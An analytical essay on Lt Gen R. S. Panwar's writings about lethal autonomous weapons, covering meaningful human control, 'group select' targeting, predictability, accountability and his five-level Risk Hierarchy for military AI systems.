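# Lt Gen R. S. Panwar on lethal autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

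## Panwar and the dispute over autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. If it can kill people, it is a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). Armed forces have had a few such weapons for decades, mostly for use against missiles and radars. The campaign against autonomous weapons began in earnest in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch (2012), a New York advocacy organisation, asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before armies came to depend on them. States have debated the question at the United Nations since 2014, for most of that time without agreeing on a definition.

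Lieutenant General R. S. Panwar served for 40 years in the Indian Army's Corps of Signals and left in 2016. According to his alumni profile, IIT Bombay's *Lt. Gen. Dr. Ravindra Singh Panwar*, he worked in communications, electronic warfare and signal intelligence, and earned a doctorate in computer science in 1992. His last post was the command of the army's college of telecommunication engineering at Mhow, according to MP-IDSA's *R S Panwar*. He makes most of his argument in two texts. One is a 2018 monograph for the United Service Institution of India, a military think tank in Delhi where he is now a Distinguished Fellow. The other is "A Qualitative Risk Evaluation Model for AI-Enabled Military Systems", a chapter published under the name Ravi Panwar in Schraagen's *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), whose contributors wrote in the first half of 2023. He also published a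 shorter article, MP-IDSA's *Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, in January 2018. The programme for a Delhi seminar, MP-IDSA's *India's Approach to AI in Military Domain & Emerging Technologies* (2025), lists him as a speaker on the chapter's risk model on 28 January 2025. The chapter is the latest known statement of his position.

### The terms, and one weapon

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air-defence radars. The Harpy circles there, searches for the kind of radar signal it is programmed to recognise, and dives on the source. In his 2024 chapter, Panwar cites it as a fully autonomous offensive weapon already in service, and adds that engineers could build its advertised features without machine learning. Autonomy and AI are separate, though most current concern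 is about the two together.

The dispute is mainly about two critical functions, selecting a target and engaging it. Few people object to an aircraft that lands itself. The Harpy performs both critical functions, at least if "selecting" means picking out a particular radar from whatever is transmitting below. One could reply that the crew did the selecting when it chose the kind of radar and the area, and much of Panwar's case builds on that argument.

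A second way to classify these weapons is by the human's role in an engagement. If the Harpy needed an operator's permission before each dive, it would have a human in the loop. If the operator could only watch and stop the attack, the human would be on the loop. But the Harpy's crew has no part in the engagement after launch, so the human is out of the loop.

Diplomats mostly argue about meaningful human control (MHC), or whatever degree of human control over the use of force is required by law and ethics. The phrase has been ambiguous from the start. Masoud Zamani's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (Lieber Institute, 2025) traces it to a 2013 policy paper on British unmanned systems. That paper called on the British government to commit to such control over individual attacks, then on the next page used the same phrase to define a class of weapon that Britain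 should never develop. Since then, some writers have treated MHC as a moral demand, others as an operational test, and others as a means of complying with existing law.

In submissions that the UN Secretary-General reported in 2024, states listed what a human must keep to have meaningful control. The list includes enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, room for legal judgment, the power to limit targets, area and duration, and the ability to change the mission or switch the weapon off. A Harpy crew has much of this, but it cannot change the mission or switch the weapon off because, as Zamani's article for the Lieber Institute points out, munitions of this type do not come back once launched. Whether the crew has meaningful control therefore depends on how many of the items are compulsory, which nobody has settled. The United States objects to the whole approach and argues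 that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges".

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on military targets, so the Harpy may dive on an air-defence radar but not on a civilian airport's radar. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain, which might rule out attacking an air-defence radar next to a crowded apartment block. The Harpy can't detect the apartment block from the radar signal, so the crew has to know about it before launch and trust that their information will still be good enough when the aircraft dives. The Martens Clause, a treaty clause for cases that no specific rule covers, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". Lawyers disagree about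 whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself.

### The case for a ban

The oldest objection is that machines are not capable enough. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), the British roboticist Noel Sharkey worried that robots cannot tell combatants from non-combatants or weigh civilian casualties against military advantage. In a newsletter article for Scientists for Global Responsibility, he described the machines intended for this work as "not bright enough to be called stupid". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), the report that launched the campaign, gave the standard example of a frightened civilian and a dangerous fighter who may make the same movements. A soldier tells them apart by understanding what the person intends, which the report argued a robot could not do. It also argued that fully autonomous weapons would probably breach the Martens Clause.

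Claims about what machines cannot do tend to become outdated, and the campaign has adjusted. In its passage on policing, Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) says that a machine might misread a person "at least at this point", and that one able to read people as well as a human does seems unlikely ever to appear. It adds that better technology would leave other objections standing, including the one from human dignity. This is a sensible retreat, but it makes the argument from competence less central than it was in 2012, when it was the campaign's main argument.

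A second objection concerns blame. A court can try a soldier who massacres civilians, but Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that if an autonomous weapon did the same, it would be hard to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer responsible. It argued that the law would then lose its power to deter and to give victims justice, a problem it calls the accountability gap. The 2025 report explains that it is hard to convict an operator under criminal law for the unpredictable act of a machine whose workings the operator could not understand, and that victims who sue the developers face obstacles in civil law. Sharkey added that an enemy might trick the robot into a wrongful killing, which would make it even harder to establish who was responsible.

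The third objection would apply even if autonomous weapons worked perfectly. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that individuals, armies and states have a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force on its own. His reason is both moral and legal: "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". Kahn (2022) quotes this as an "admirably clear statement" of the view, which Kahn calls Prohibitionism. Human Rights Watch, which helped to found the 270-member coalition Stop Killer Robots, makes a similar argument based on dignity. It says a machine that kills by matching heat, weight or shape to a profile treats the person as a set of data points and cannot understand what it is destroying.

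Other worries are that leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers may go to war more readily, and that autocrats could turn such weapons on their own people. But the three objections above are the ones Panwar has to answer.

In 2012 Human Rights Watch wanted an absolute prohibition on fully autonomous weapons. It said such weapons did not yet exist and counted the systems then in service as precursors. This differs from Panwar's description of the Harpy because the two define fully autonomous weapons differently, though they are discussing much the same hardware. By 2025 the organisation was asking for a treaty that would prohibit weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, as well as any autonomous weapon that targets people. The treaty would regulate all other autonomous weapons so that humans keep meaningful control of them. Human Rights Watch counts at least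 129 countries that support negotiating a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. A Harpy, which hunts radars, might well be regulated rather than banned.

### The case against a ban

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, starts from the behaviour of human soldiers, who are frightened and tired and sometimes want revenge. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it is surer of the target. Arkin (2014), in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, presents fewer civilian casualties as one hope for such weapons. He does not think a machine needs a person's full moral faculties to obey the law of war, and he leaves open how far robots will match human soldiers in obeying it.

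This argument is conditional and depends heavily on research that may not succeed. It still poses a problem for supporters of a ban, because if the machines did kill fewer civilians, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch answers in its 2025 report that people do violate rights, "sometimes egregiously", but can also respect the rights of others and face the consequences when they fail, while machines can do neither. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it does not address Arkin's point about the number of deaths, so it should carry little weight with someone who cares mainly about how many civilians die.

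Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, replied to *Losing Humanity* on legal grounds in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He distinguishes whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, as it would be if nobody could ever aim it at a specific military target, from whether a particular use of it is unlawful. *Losing Humanity* tends to conflate the two. A machine that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier would be illegal to use in a city, but it could be legal in a stretch of desert that holds nothing but tanks, or on the high seas far from shipping lanes. Schmitt also gives the Martens Clause a small role, because treaties already regulate weapons in such detail that the clause has few gaps left to fill.

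The desert case is a strong argument against the claim that every autonomous weapon breaks existing law. It is a weaker argument against a new treaty, since campaigners can accept that the case is lawful today and still want the law changed. It does not answer Asaro's objection, which is about who makes the decision, and that is the same in the desert as in the city.

In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman expect autonomy to arrive in small steps, as designers automate one function after another to keep pace with faster weapons. They argue that this gradual change will leave no obvious place for a treaty to draw a line, and that inspectors would struggle to tell which side of it a weapon was on. Panwar makes the same point in engineering terms in his chapter. Autonomy is usually a software function that an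 operator can switch on or off, and an outsider cannot tell by looking at the weapon whether it is on. Anderson and Waxman also think it a mistake to give up a real reduction in battlefield harm for the sake of always having a person to put on trial.

The campaigners agree that autonomous weapons will arrive gradually. Sharkey expected them to come in piecemeal, with little warning, and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that states would be harder to persuade once they had invested. The campaigners see this as a reason to ban the weapons early, while Anderson and Waxman expect it to make a ban fail, leaving states that respect the ban at a disadvantage to those that do not. The underlying disagreement is about whether governments would comply with a ban, which neither side can show from the technology.

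Instead of a treaty, Anderson and Waxman wanted common standards to grow out of national rules, beginning with those of the United States. But a government can withdraw its own rules whenever it likes. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a Defense Department memo of January 2026 apparently dropped the requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That requirement was the core of the American rules, so if the memo did drop it, the alternative to a ban is weaker than it looked in 2013.

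### Panwar's position

In 2018 Panwar mostly agreed with Arkin, Schmitt, and Anderson and Waxman. In 2024 he still defended autonomy in many weapons, but by then he also argued for banning three classes of fully autonomous weapons: nuclear weapons, weapons that keep learning in the field, and weapons that seek out human beings. The last of these bans is close to one of the two prohibitions that Human Rights Watch now calls for.

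## Levels of autonomy and where human control is exercised

Panwar's defence of autonomous weapons depends on when he thinks the human decision takes place. In his 2018 monograph he divided a weapon's work into six functions: activate, navigate, identify, select, engage and assess. A machine may perform any of these on its own, or only part of one, so he treated autonomy as a continuum. With the Harpy, a person only activates the weapon. The aircraft then navigates, identifies and selects a radar, and dives on it. Because the dive destroys the aircraft, somebody else has to assess the damage.

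He kept to this view in "AI and the Rise of Autonomous Weapons", his essay in Rajagopalan's *Future Warfare and Technology* (2022). He wrote that a spear is fully manual, but that a weapon under no human control is hard to imagine, and that any line between classes of weapon is "at best, blurred". Similarly, Annett and Giordano (2025) write in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that a system is not autonomous as a whole just because it performs some functions autonomously.

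Panwar therefore thinks the labels "in", "on" and "out of the loop" miss what matters in targeting. They classify a weapon by what a person can do during the engagement and leave out who chose the targets beforehand, how narrowly, and where. A missile restricted to one bridge and a drone free to roam a province could both be out of the loop. Some recent American writers agree. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for MHC but thinks the loop "has outlived its usefulness" as systems have become more complex. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, urges the Pentagon not to "fixate on what an operator can or cannot do" after activation, and to define the human judgment it wants across the whole engagement.

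Panwar's 2022 essay adds two more examples of autonomy without AI: the Harop, which succeeded the Harpy, and the Phalanx, an American gun system that has defended ships since 1978. AI can still make a difference. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that weapons that use AI in targeting pose new risks and need separate rules. A receiver that compares a radar signal with a stored list is much easier to check than a neural network trained to recognise tanks. Panwar would probably accept this, since he attributes most of today's AI risk to neural networks.

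### Three missions

Panwar tested his view on three scenarios in 2018. In the first, a commander sends a swarm of armed drones against enemy tanks in 100 square kilometres of desert with no civilians in it. The commander decides what kind of target to attack and where, then activates the swarm. The drones fly to the area, search for tanks, divide the targets among themselves, and strike without further human approval. Panwar accepts this because the commander has dealt with the hard legal questions before launch. If every tank in the area is an enemy tank and nobody else is there, the drones only have to recognise a tank.

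The second scenario is a strike on logistics sites. Depots don't move, so planners can study in advance what they store, who works there and what is nearby. The commander chooses the sites, and the weapon finds and hits them. This is not very different from programming a cruise missile, and Panwar accepts it too. Targets are easier to recognise than in the desert, but proportionality may be harder to judge because civilians drive lorries and work in depots.

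In the third scenario, the commander sends a drone against terrorists living among civilians. A tank can be recognized by its shape and heat signature, but a terrorist may look exactly like his neighbors, and the people around him keep moving. However carefully the commander prepares, the drone would have to decide for itself who is a fighter and how much harm to bystanders is acceptable. Panwar rejects this use. In his 2024 chapter, *A Qualitative Risk Evaluation Model for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, he wrote that proper rules of engagement would forbid using a weapon designed to destroy tanks in empty desert against terrorists hidden among civilians.

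The drone might navigate, identify and engage by itself in all three scenarios. Panwar's verdict depends on how much legal judgment remains after launch. In the desert scenario, the commander has chosen all the tanks in the area as a group, though nobody knows which tank a given drone will hit. Panwar calls this "group select". He concludes that meaningful human control (MHC) does not require a human to approve every release of force, provided a human has chosen the group.

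Some wartime evidence supports making decisions earlier. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, notes that friendly fire caused 17 percent of US casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003, so a human decision at the trigger does not guarantee against error. It found that moving some critical tasks to an earlier stage of targeting was more successful. From 2009, for instance, the international force in Afghanistan put more effort into observing the normal pattern of life in a place before an operation. This supports Panwar's view that people judge better before the shooting starts. But soldiers in Afghanistan still decided whether to fire, so the evidence favours adding an early decision and is of little use for judging what happens when an army removes the decision at the trigger.

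### What "select" means

Panwar's 2018 list treated "identify" and "select" as separate functions. In the 2024 chapter he argues that "select" has two meanings, and that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't specify which one applies. In the first, the weapon works out which enemy assets to attack and draws up its own target list. In the second, a human supplies the list or a description, and the weapon recognises whatever fits it. Panwar finds the second meaning in the Dutch government's definition, which refers to targets "matching certain predefined criteria", and in the Pentagon's, which allows for "a specific group of targets".

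In the second sense, everything depends on the description that the human provides. Panwar's examples run from narrow to very broad:

| Description | His examples | His view |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | A precise location; one radar's unique signature; one ship's visual profile | Acceptable |
| Parameterised | The hangars on a particular airfield; enemy tanks in a given area, with a time limit | Acceptable |
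| More general | Any enemy tank in the battlespace or in enemy territory | Perhaps feasible, but too much leeway for a responsible state |
| Open-ended | Everything that adds to the enemy's combat potential | The weapon draws up its own target list |

The desert swarm uses a parameterised description, so the chapter defines group select more exactly. A human must provide the description and set limits of time and area, and the weapon may only identify and engage. Panwar regards this as the highest level of autonomy that a responsible state would consider. Whoever writes the description is also responsible for ensuring that the attack respects distinction, proportionality and military necessity.

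Panwar's test of a responsible description is whether the weapon destroys "the very same target(s)" that the human meant to destroy. This is clear enough for one ship, but for a group of tanks it could mean two things. If the commander intended to destroy anything that fits the description, any weapon that works properly passes. If the commander would have had to approve each tank on seeing it, the test is much stricter, and destroying a tank whose crew is trying to surrender would fail it. Panwar's argument is reassuring only on the stricter reading, but it is hard to see how a commander could be sure of meeting that test before launch.

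He also gives no figure for the maximum area. He accepts a hundred square kilometres and rejects the whole battlespace, but most real operations will fall between the two.

Panwar expected the open-ended case to need artificial general intelligence, which he called "the realm of fantasy". This seems too complacent, because a machine can evidently help draw up a target list without general intelligence. He reports in a 2022 essay that Israel used AI in Gaza in May 2021 to extract targeting information from intercepted signals, images, human sources and maps. If software proposes 200 targets and a commander signs the list, a human has nominally performed group select, but Panwar's account does not specify how closely the commander must have examined it. Zamani's 2025 article for the Lieber Institute raises a related problem about systems that plan operations in place of human staff, where a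 long gap may separate the human decision from the final strike.

### The operator who can only watch and stop

In his 2022 essay, Panwar reserved the term "full autonomy" for weapons with a human out of the loop. The 2024 chapter cites that essay when it introduces on-the-loop control, but treats such control as equivalent to full autonomy. He reasons that an operator would find it difficult to exercise "in a fast-paced and unpredictable battlespace". If a swarm is hitting several tanks a minute, an operator has to notice the wrong target, decide to spare it and get the order through before the drone dives.

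Panwar is more pessimistic about human supervision than many supporters of regulation. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), a legal commentary, prefers that a human supervise the weapon throughout its operation and be able to intervene. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) agrees with Panwar and warns that on-the-loop oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions". Its reasons include short decision times and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it.

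Panwar is right about fast engagements, but his change gives up something useful in slower ones. An operator watching a drone search for a single ship over several hours may well have time to call it off. The change also fits awkwardly with his continuum, since it leaves only two main classes, fully autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones that need a human's approval. He says he made the division to keep his risk model simple. That is reasonable for a model, but it should not decide whether operators are given a way to stop a weapon.

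### One attack or many

Human Rights Watch wants humans to control the selection and engagement of targets in every individual attack. It does not consider choosing a group of targets or controlling the overall operation to be enough. It also calls scenarios like the empty desert narrow constructs. An army that buys a swarm for the desert may be tempted to use it in a town when the war moves there.

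Panwar answers that second objection by appealing to military ethos. He assumes that responsible armed forces want to obey the law, and that their rules of engagement will prevent a weapon meant for the desert from being used elsewhere. He argues that if regulators instead presume deliberate misuse or negligence, armies will lose the benefit of smarter weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Programming Systems Like Soldiers* (2022) similarly argues that armed forces can confine autonomous weapons to situations in which their use is lawful. Engineers can program a weapon to stay within an area, but people may still enter that area, and an army losing a war may redraw its boundary. Panwar's reply therefore depends on trust in the army using the weapon.

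The objection about individual attacks is partly a dispute over a word. Richard Moyes, of the British organisation Article 36, helped develop the idea of MHC and ties control to attacks that are bounded in time and space. His version does not require a human to trigger every strike. According to a commentary from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, MHC was about processes and rules that humans create and govern, and was never an argument for "direct physical control over weapons systems", a point on which Moyes and Panwar agree.

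Panwar and Moyes no longer agree if the attack becomes too large. If the swarm searches the desert for 20 minutes, one could call that a single attack with several targets, and a commander with good information could plausibly judge it as a whole. If the drones stay for three days and strike whatever tanks drive in, the commander is no longer judging an attack in the ordinary sense, because most of the relevant facts do not exist yet. Moyes's account would count against the second mission even if every tank turned out to be a lawful target. Panwar's limits of time and area would also count against it, but he presents them as part of a good target description, while Moyes thinks they make control possible.

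Legal writers have not settled where the limit lies. States in the UN talks have agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that this is "exactly where the international consensus stops". Zamani, in an article for the Lieber Institute, argues that MHC works better as a framework for reviewing and designing weapons than as a test for decisions in battle. Under this framework, humans would exercise control at particular stages, for instance by building safeguards suited to the context before deployment. This is close to Panwar's position, although Zamani also wants stringent and regular legal reviews of the weapons.

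### After launch

The desert scenario depends on facts that may change. A family fleeing the fighting could drive into the area ten minutes after launch, or a tank crew could climb out to surrender. In law, distinction applies to every attack, though Panwar is said to treat it as "not needed" where there are no civilians. The rule is easy to obey in an empty desert, as long as somebody has checked that it is empty and it stays that way. Even without civilians, the law protects soldiers who are wounded or have clearly surrendered, as well as medical vehicles, some of which are armoured and tracked like tanks.

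The duty to take precautions continues during an attack. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those responsible must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. India has not joined the Protocol, but lawyers widely regard this rule as customary law that binds all states. In a draft resolution, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) went further and said that users must be able to adjust or nullify a weapon's effects if necessary, a requirement that would exclude a swarm that nobody can recall.

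An army could answer that it cannot recall an artillery shell either, and that gunners often fire at people they can't see. This is a good answer for short missions, but a swarm may search for hours, whereas a shell lands within a minute or two, leaving little time for the gunner's information to go out of date. The commander's judgment gets less reliable the longer the drones fly and the more easily people can enter the area. Panwar's best reply is therefore his limits on time and area, and the desert case is convincing only if those limits are tight.

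Panwar cannot easily rely on a human supervisor to stop the weapon, since he doubts that such control works in fast combat. The control link may also fail. Zamani cites Russia's Uran-9 combat robot, whose remote control frequently malfunctioned in Syria.

The machine could also watch for newcomers. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* suggests using AI to warn of "transient civilians", people who pass through an area during an operation. A drone could break off its attack whenever it detected someone on foot or an unexpected car. It would then be doing some of the distinguishing between civilians and military targets that group select was supposed to leave to the commander. But this is safer than letting a machine choose whom to kill, because a false alarm would only cause the drone to spare a tank. The drone could still miss the family in the car, so the commander would need a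 good reason to expect the area to stay free of civilians.

### The Martens Clause

Asaro objects to letting machines decide to kill, an objection that better sensors and shorter missions do not answer and that campaigners connect with the Martens Clause. In his 2024 chapter, Panwar replies that a human always selects the target, either by naming one object or by describing a group, unless one imagines something like Skynet, the self-aware network in the *Terminator* films. If a human selects the target, he argues, the machine never decides who dies and the appeal to the clause fails. He adds that the phrase "killer robots" wrongly treats weapons as human agents.

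The reply works fairly well for an explicit target. If a commander orders a missile to hit a particular ship, few people would say that the missile chose to kill the crew. The reply is weaker for the swarm, where the commander has decided to destroy tanks in the area but has not decided about any particular crew. Someone who shares Asaro's view could say that the machine still decided to kill these people at this moment. Panwar would have to answer that a decision about the group covers each member of it. Armies have long made such decisions when they shell a position or lay a minefield, though the comparison with minefields will not reassure many campaigners.

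By Panwar's reasoning, a weapon that sought out enemy soldiers would not breach the Martens Clause, because a human could describe a group of soldiers just as a human describes a group of tanks. Yet he wants to ban weapons that seek out human beings, partly to respect "the spirit behind Martens Clause", while conceding that the moral argument against them appears weak because weapons are designed to kill people anyway. The ban may still be wise, since a machine can recognise a tank more reliably than it can distinguish a fighter from a farmer. But if the clause counts against a drone that seeks out soldiers, a target description written by a human cannot be enough to satisfy it, and Panwar needs another reason why the crew inside a tank should have less protection than a soldier walking beside it.

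## Predictability, accountability and trust

A commander who orders a swarm to destroy the tanks in an area relies on each drone to recognise tanks. Drones can do this with machine learning, in which engineers train a neural network on many examples and the network forms its own rules for telling tanks from other things. The worry is that nobody can be sure how the network will respond to something new. In his 2018 monograph, Panwar argued that engineers can keep such weapons predictable. He compared them with self-driving cars, which also rely on machine learning and can kill people when they go wrong. He suggested that designers put the learning in separate modules and keep the decision step under strict control.

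Under Panwar's separation, one module might learn to recognise vehicles and another to steer round obstacles, while ordinary code that an engineer can inspect controls whether the weapon fires. The code could block firing outside a boundary or after a certain hour, and those limits would hold however badly the recognition module performed. But the separation does little to prevent misidentification. A rule to fire only at tanks relies on the recognition module, so if that module mistakes a bus for a tank, the code will fire on the bus.

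### The comparison with cars

Driverless cars have performed well enough since 2018 to make the comparison worth considering. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs thousands of them on American roads and says they greatly reduce crashes that cause injury. If autonomous weapons could reduce harm to a similar degree, Arkin's hope of fewer civilian deaths would seem more realistic.

Waymo's robotaxis still make mistakes that a human driver would rarely make. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported in June that several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. In November Waymo recalled more than 4,400 because cars had entered closed freeway lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the company changed its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but a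 few days later three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that California barred the cars from its freeways. It also reports that most of their illegal passes of stopped school buses came after an update meant to prevent them. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes.

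A machine can therefore be safer than people on average and still be hard to predict in a particular case. Waymo's errors are also easier to find and correct, because police, passengers and regulators notice them and engineers can send a correction to the whole fleet. After a strike behind enemy lines, there may be nobody to report that the weapon hit a bus by mistake.

Self-driving cars also don't face an enemy trying to deceive them. Road workers put out cones so that drivers will see them, whereas an opposing army would build decoys, disguise its tanks and look for whatever confuses the network. A trick that worked could be used against every drone with the same software. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation*, the 2025 paper that proposes separate rules for AI weapons, lists poor reliability in unfamiliar environments among their risks, and armies often fight in places where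 nobody has collected training data. In Panwar's favour, an empty desert is simpler than a city street, and a drone can hold its fire when a target is uncertain, while a car in traffic has to do something. The comparison gives some support for his narrow missions but very little for anything more ambitious.

### Panwar's account in 2024

By 2024 Panwar was more cautious. He attributes most of the risk to neural networks learning directly from data, which may be biased, unrepresentative or poisoned by an enemy. Even the developers do not adequately understand how a network turns inputs into outputs, so engineers call it a black box. He thinks these two features are the main causes of brittleness, the tendency of a system that usually works well to fail catastrophically in an unusual case.

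Panwar's greatest concern is online learning, in which a weapon keeps learning after its makers have tested and fielded it. Its behaviour could then change in ways that nobody has tested. He wants to ban online learning that affects a weapon's critical functions. He does not object to an army retraining a network on new data, testing the new version and then installing it.

This distinction is clear, but Panwar calls only weapons that keep learning after deployment "unpredictable," and a network that has stopped learning can still surprise its users. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat predictability as a spectrum and doubt that any real weapon sits at either end. A fixed network has the advantage that testers examine the same software that is deployed. But they can test it only in situations they have thought of, and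 brittleness is mostly a problem in unforeseen ones.

### Who answers for a mistake

Panwar argues in the chapter that a machine has no agency, so responsibility always stays with the people who develop and use a weapon, however autonomous it is. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, agrees. He writes in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* that he sees no substantive difference between accountability with AI and without it. Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal of the Indian Army also said at a Delhi summit in February 2026 that only humans can exercise judgment and bear responsibility, according to Business Standard's *Command authority will remain paramount* (2026).

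Human Rights Watch could accept all of this, because its accountability gap is about whether a court can enforce that responsibility against anyone. Suppose a drone in the desert swarm destroys an ambulance that its network misclassified as an armoured vehicle. The commander had good intelligence, the drone had passed its tests, and the engineers had met the required standard. A prosecutor seeking a war-crimes conviction normally has to prove intent, or at least recklessness, and may not be able to prove either against the commander or the engineers. In that case, the state might owe compensation, but no individual would be guilty.

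One could reply that the same thing happens when an ordinary missile goes astray, and few people conclude that missiles should be illegal. That reply is reasonable while such accidents are rare, but it gets weaker as armies delegate more to machines, because more of the deaths will then look like accidents. A commentary in Firstpost, an Indian news outlet, warns that if armies field autonomous weapons before they have standards for testing and audit, accountability "collapses into after-the-fact investigation of opaque models". Panwar could answer much of this by requiring a named officer to sign for the test results, the target description and the limits of each mission, so that a court could at least try someone for carelessness.

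Panwar is inconsistent about whether accountability always stays with humans. He lists a lack of accountability among the undesirable effects of greater autonomy, and one of his reasons for banning fully autonomous nuclear weapons is that a human should be accountable for their use. That reason would not support a ban if humans were always accountable anyway. He seems to accept that autonomy weakens accountability in practice, at least when the stakes are highest.

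### The Risk Hierarchy

Panwar's main proposal for handling these risks is the Risk Hierarchy, a model that sorts military systems into five levels so that armies can apply the strictest precautions to the most dangerous ones. He thinks uniform rules would hold back harmless systems and dilute the effort spent on dangerous ones. He had a precedent in the European Union's proposed AI Act, which ranked civilian systems in four levels and excluded military ones. Shanahan and others refined the model with him in unofficial talks between experts from several countries, and presented it at a summit on military AI in the Netherlands in February 2023.

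Panwar describes each weapon by five parameters:

- how its sensors, decision-making and firing are arranged: on one platform, across a network, or in a swarm
- its autonomy: semi-autonomous, fully autonomous, or online learning
- its target: non-lethal (equipment only), lethal, or human-targeting
- its role: offensive, or purely defensive
- its destructive power: nuclear, or non-nuclear

These values allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. Many don't need their own class, because one value can determine whether a weapon is acceptable. For example, a fully autonomous nuclear weapon is unacceptable whatever its other features. Panwar reduces the 108 combinations to ten weapon classes and adds two classes of decision-support system, software that informs or advises commanders but does not fire weapons.

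| Level | Classes | Panwar's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unacceptable | Fully autonomous nuclear weapons; online-learning weapons; fully autonomous human-targeting weapons | Hypothetical only |
| 2. High | Semi-autonomous nuclear weapons; swarms; fully autonomous weapons on one platform; decision nodes of fully autonomous networks | Poseidon, a Russian nuclear torpedo; XQ-58 Valkyrie, an American drone; Kargu-2 |
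| 3. Medium | Sensors and shooters of fully autonomous networks; purely defensive fully autonomous weapons; other semi-autonomous weapons | Iron Dome; Bayraktar TB2 |
| 4. Trust Requirements | Critical decision support | Software that suggests attack options |
| 5. Negligible | Other decision support | Logistics and maintenance software |

Panwar rates the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish armed drone, as medium risk because a human approves its attacks. He gives Israel's Iron Dome the same rating because, although it is fully autonomous by his definition, it only shoots down incoming weapons. He rates the Kargu-2, another Turkish drone, as high risk because it is fully autonomous, offensive and lethal.

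Panwar ranks systems by the harm they could do if they malfunctioned, whatever technology they use. A Harpy with a neural network would therefore be placed at the same level as one with a stored list of radar signals. He would deal with the difference later, through testing. That makes sense only if armies have detailed requirements for each level. The chapter offers general considerations, such as stricter reviews at higher levels, and leaves the detailed requirements to future work.

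### The three bans

Panwar concedes there are arguments against each ban at Level 1. For example, some people regard a fully autonomous nuclear weapon as the ultimate deterrent. He would ban it anyway, because a malfunction would be catastrophic.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its position on predictability goes further than Panwar's. Blanchard and colleagues quote its proposal to prohibit weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", whether because of their design or the way an army uses them. A fixed neural network that nobody could explain might be banned under this proposal, while Panwar would allow it after rigorous testing. His rule is easier to apply because engineers know whether they have left the learning switched on. The Red Cross rule addresses the danger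 more directly, but someone has to decide how much understanding is sufficient.

Shanahan's version of the model drops the ban on human-targeting weapons. His standard example of an excessive risk is AI that replaces human judgment in launching a nuclear weapon, and he says the category could also include lethal weapons that keep learning while in use. He would normally put other autonomous weapons, "even those with lethal capabilities", at the high or medium level. He also adds a parameter for whether a weapon's effects are reversible. Panwar and Shanahan, both retired generals, worked on the same framework but disagree about its most controversial ban. The parameters only sort weapons into classes, and people still have to decide which classes to prohibit.

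### Trust and decision support

At Level 4, Trust Requirements, Panwar worries most about automation bias in the commanders who use the software. His remedy is explainable AI (XAI), a set of techniques meant to show people why a system gave an output. For example, a program might highlight the part of an image that led it to report a tank, and an officer who sees that it highlighted a shadow can reject the report. Panwar suggests making XAI mandatory for critical decision support but admits that the techniques are immature. Until they improve, he wants armies to train commanders to trust the software neither too much nor too little.

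This is still roughly the standard advice. An April 2025 review by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends practical precautions for commanders who use such software. Shinghal's principles for military AI include transparency and training for commanders, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*.

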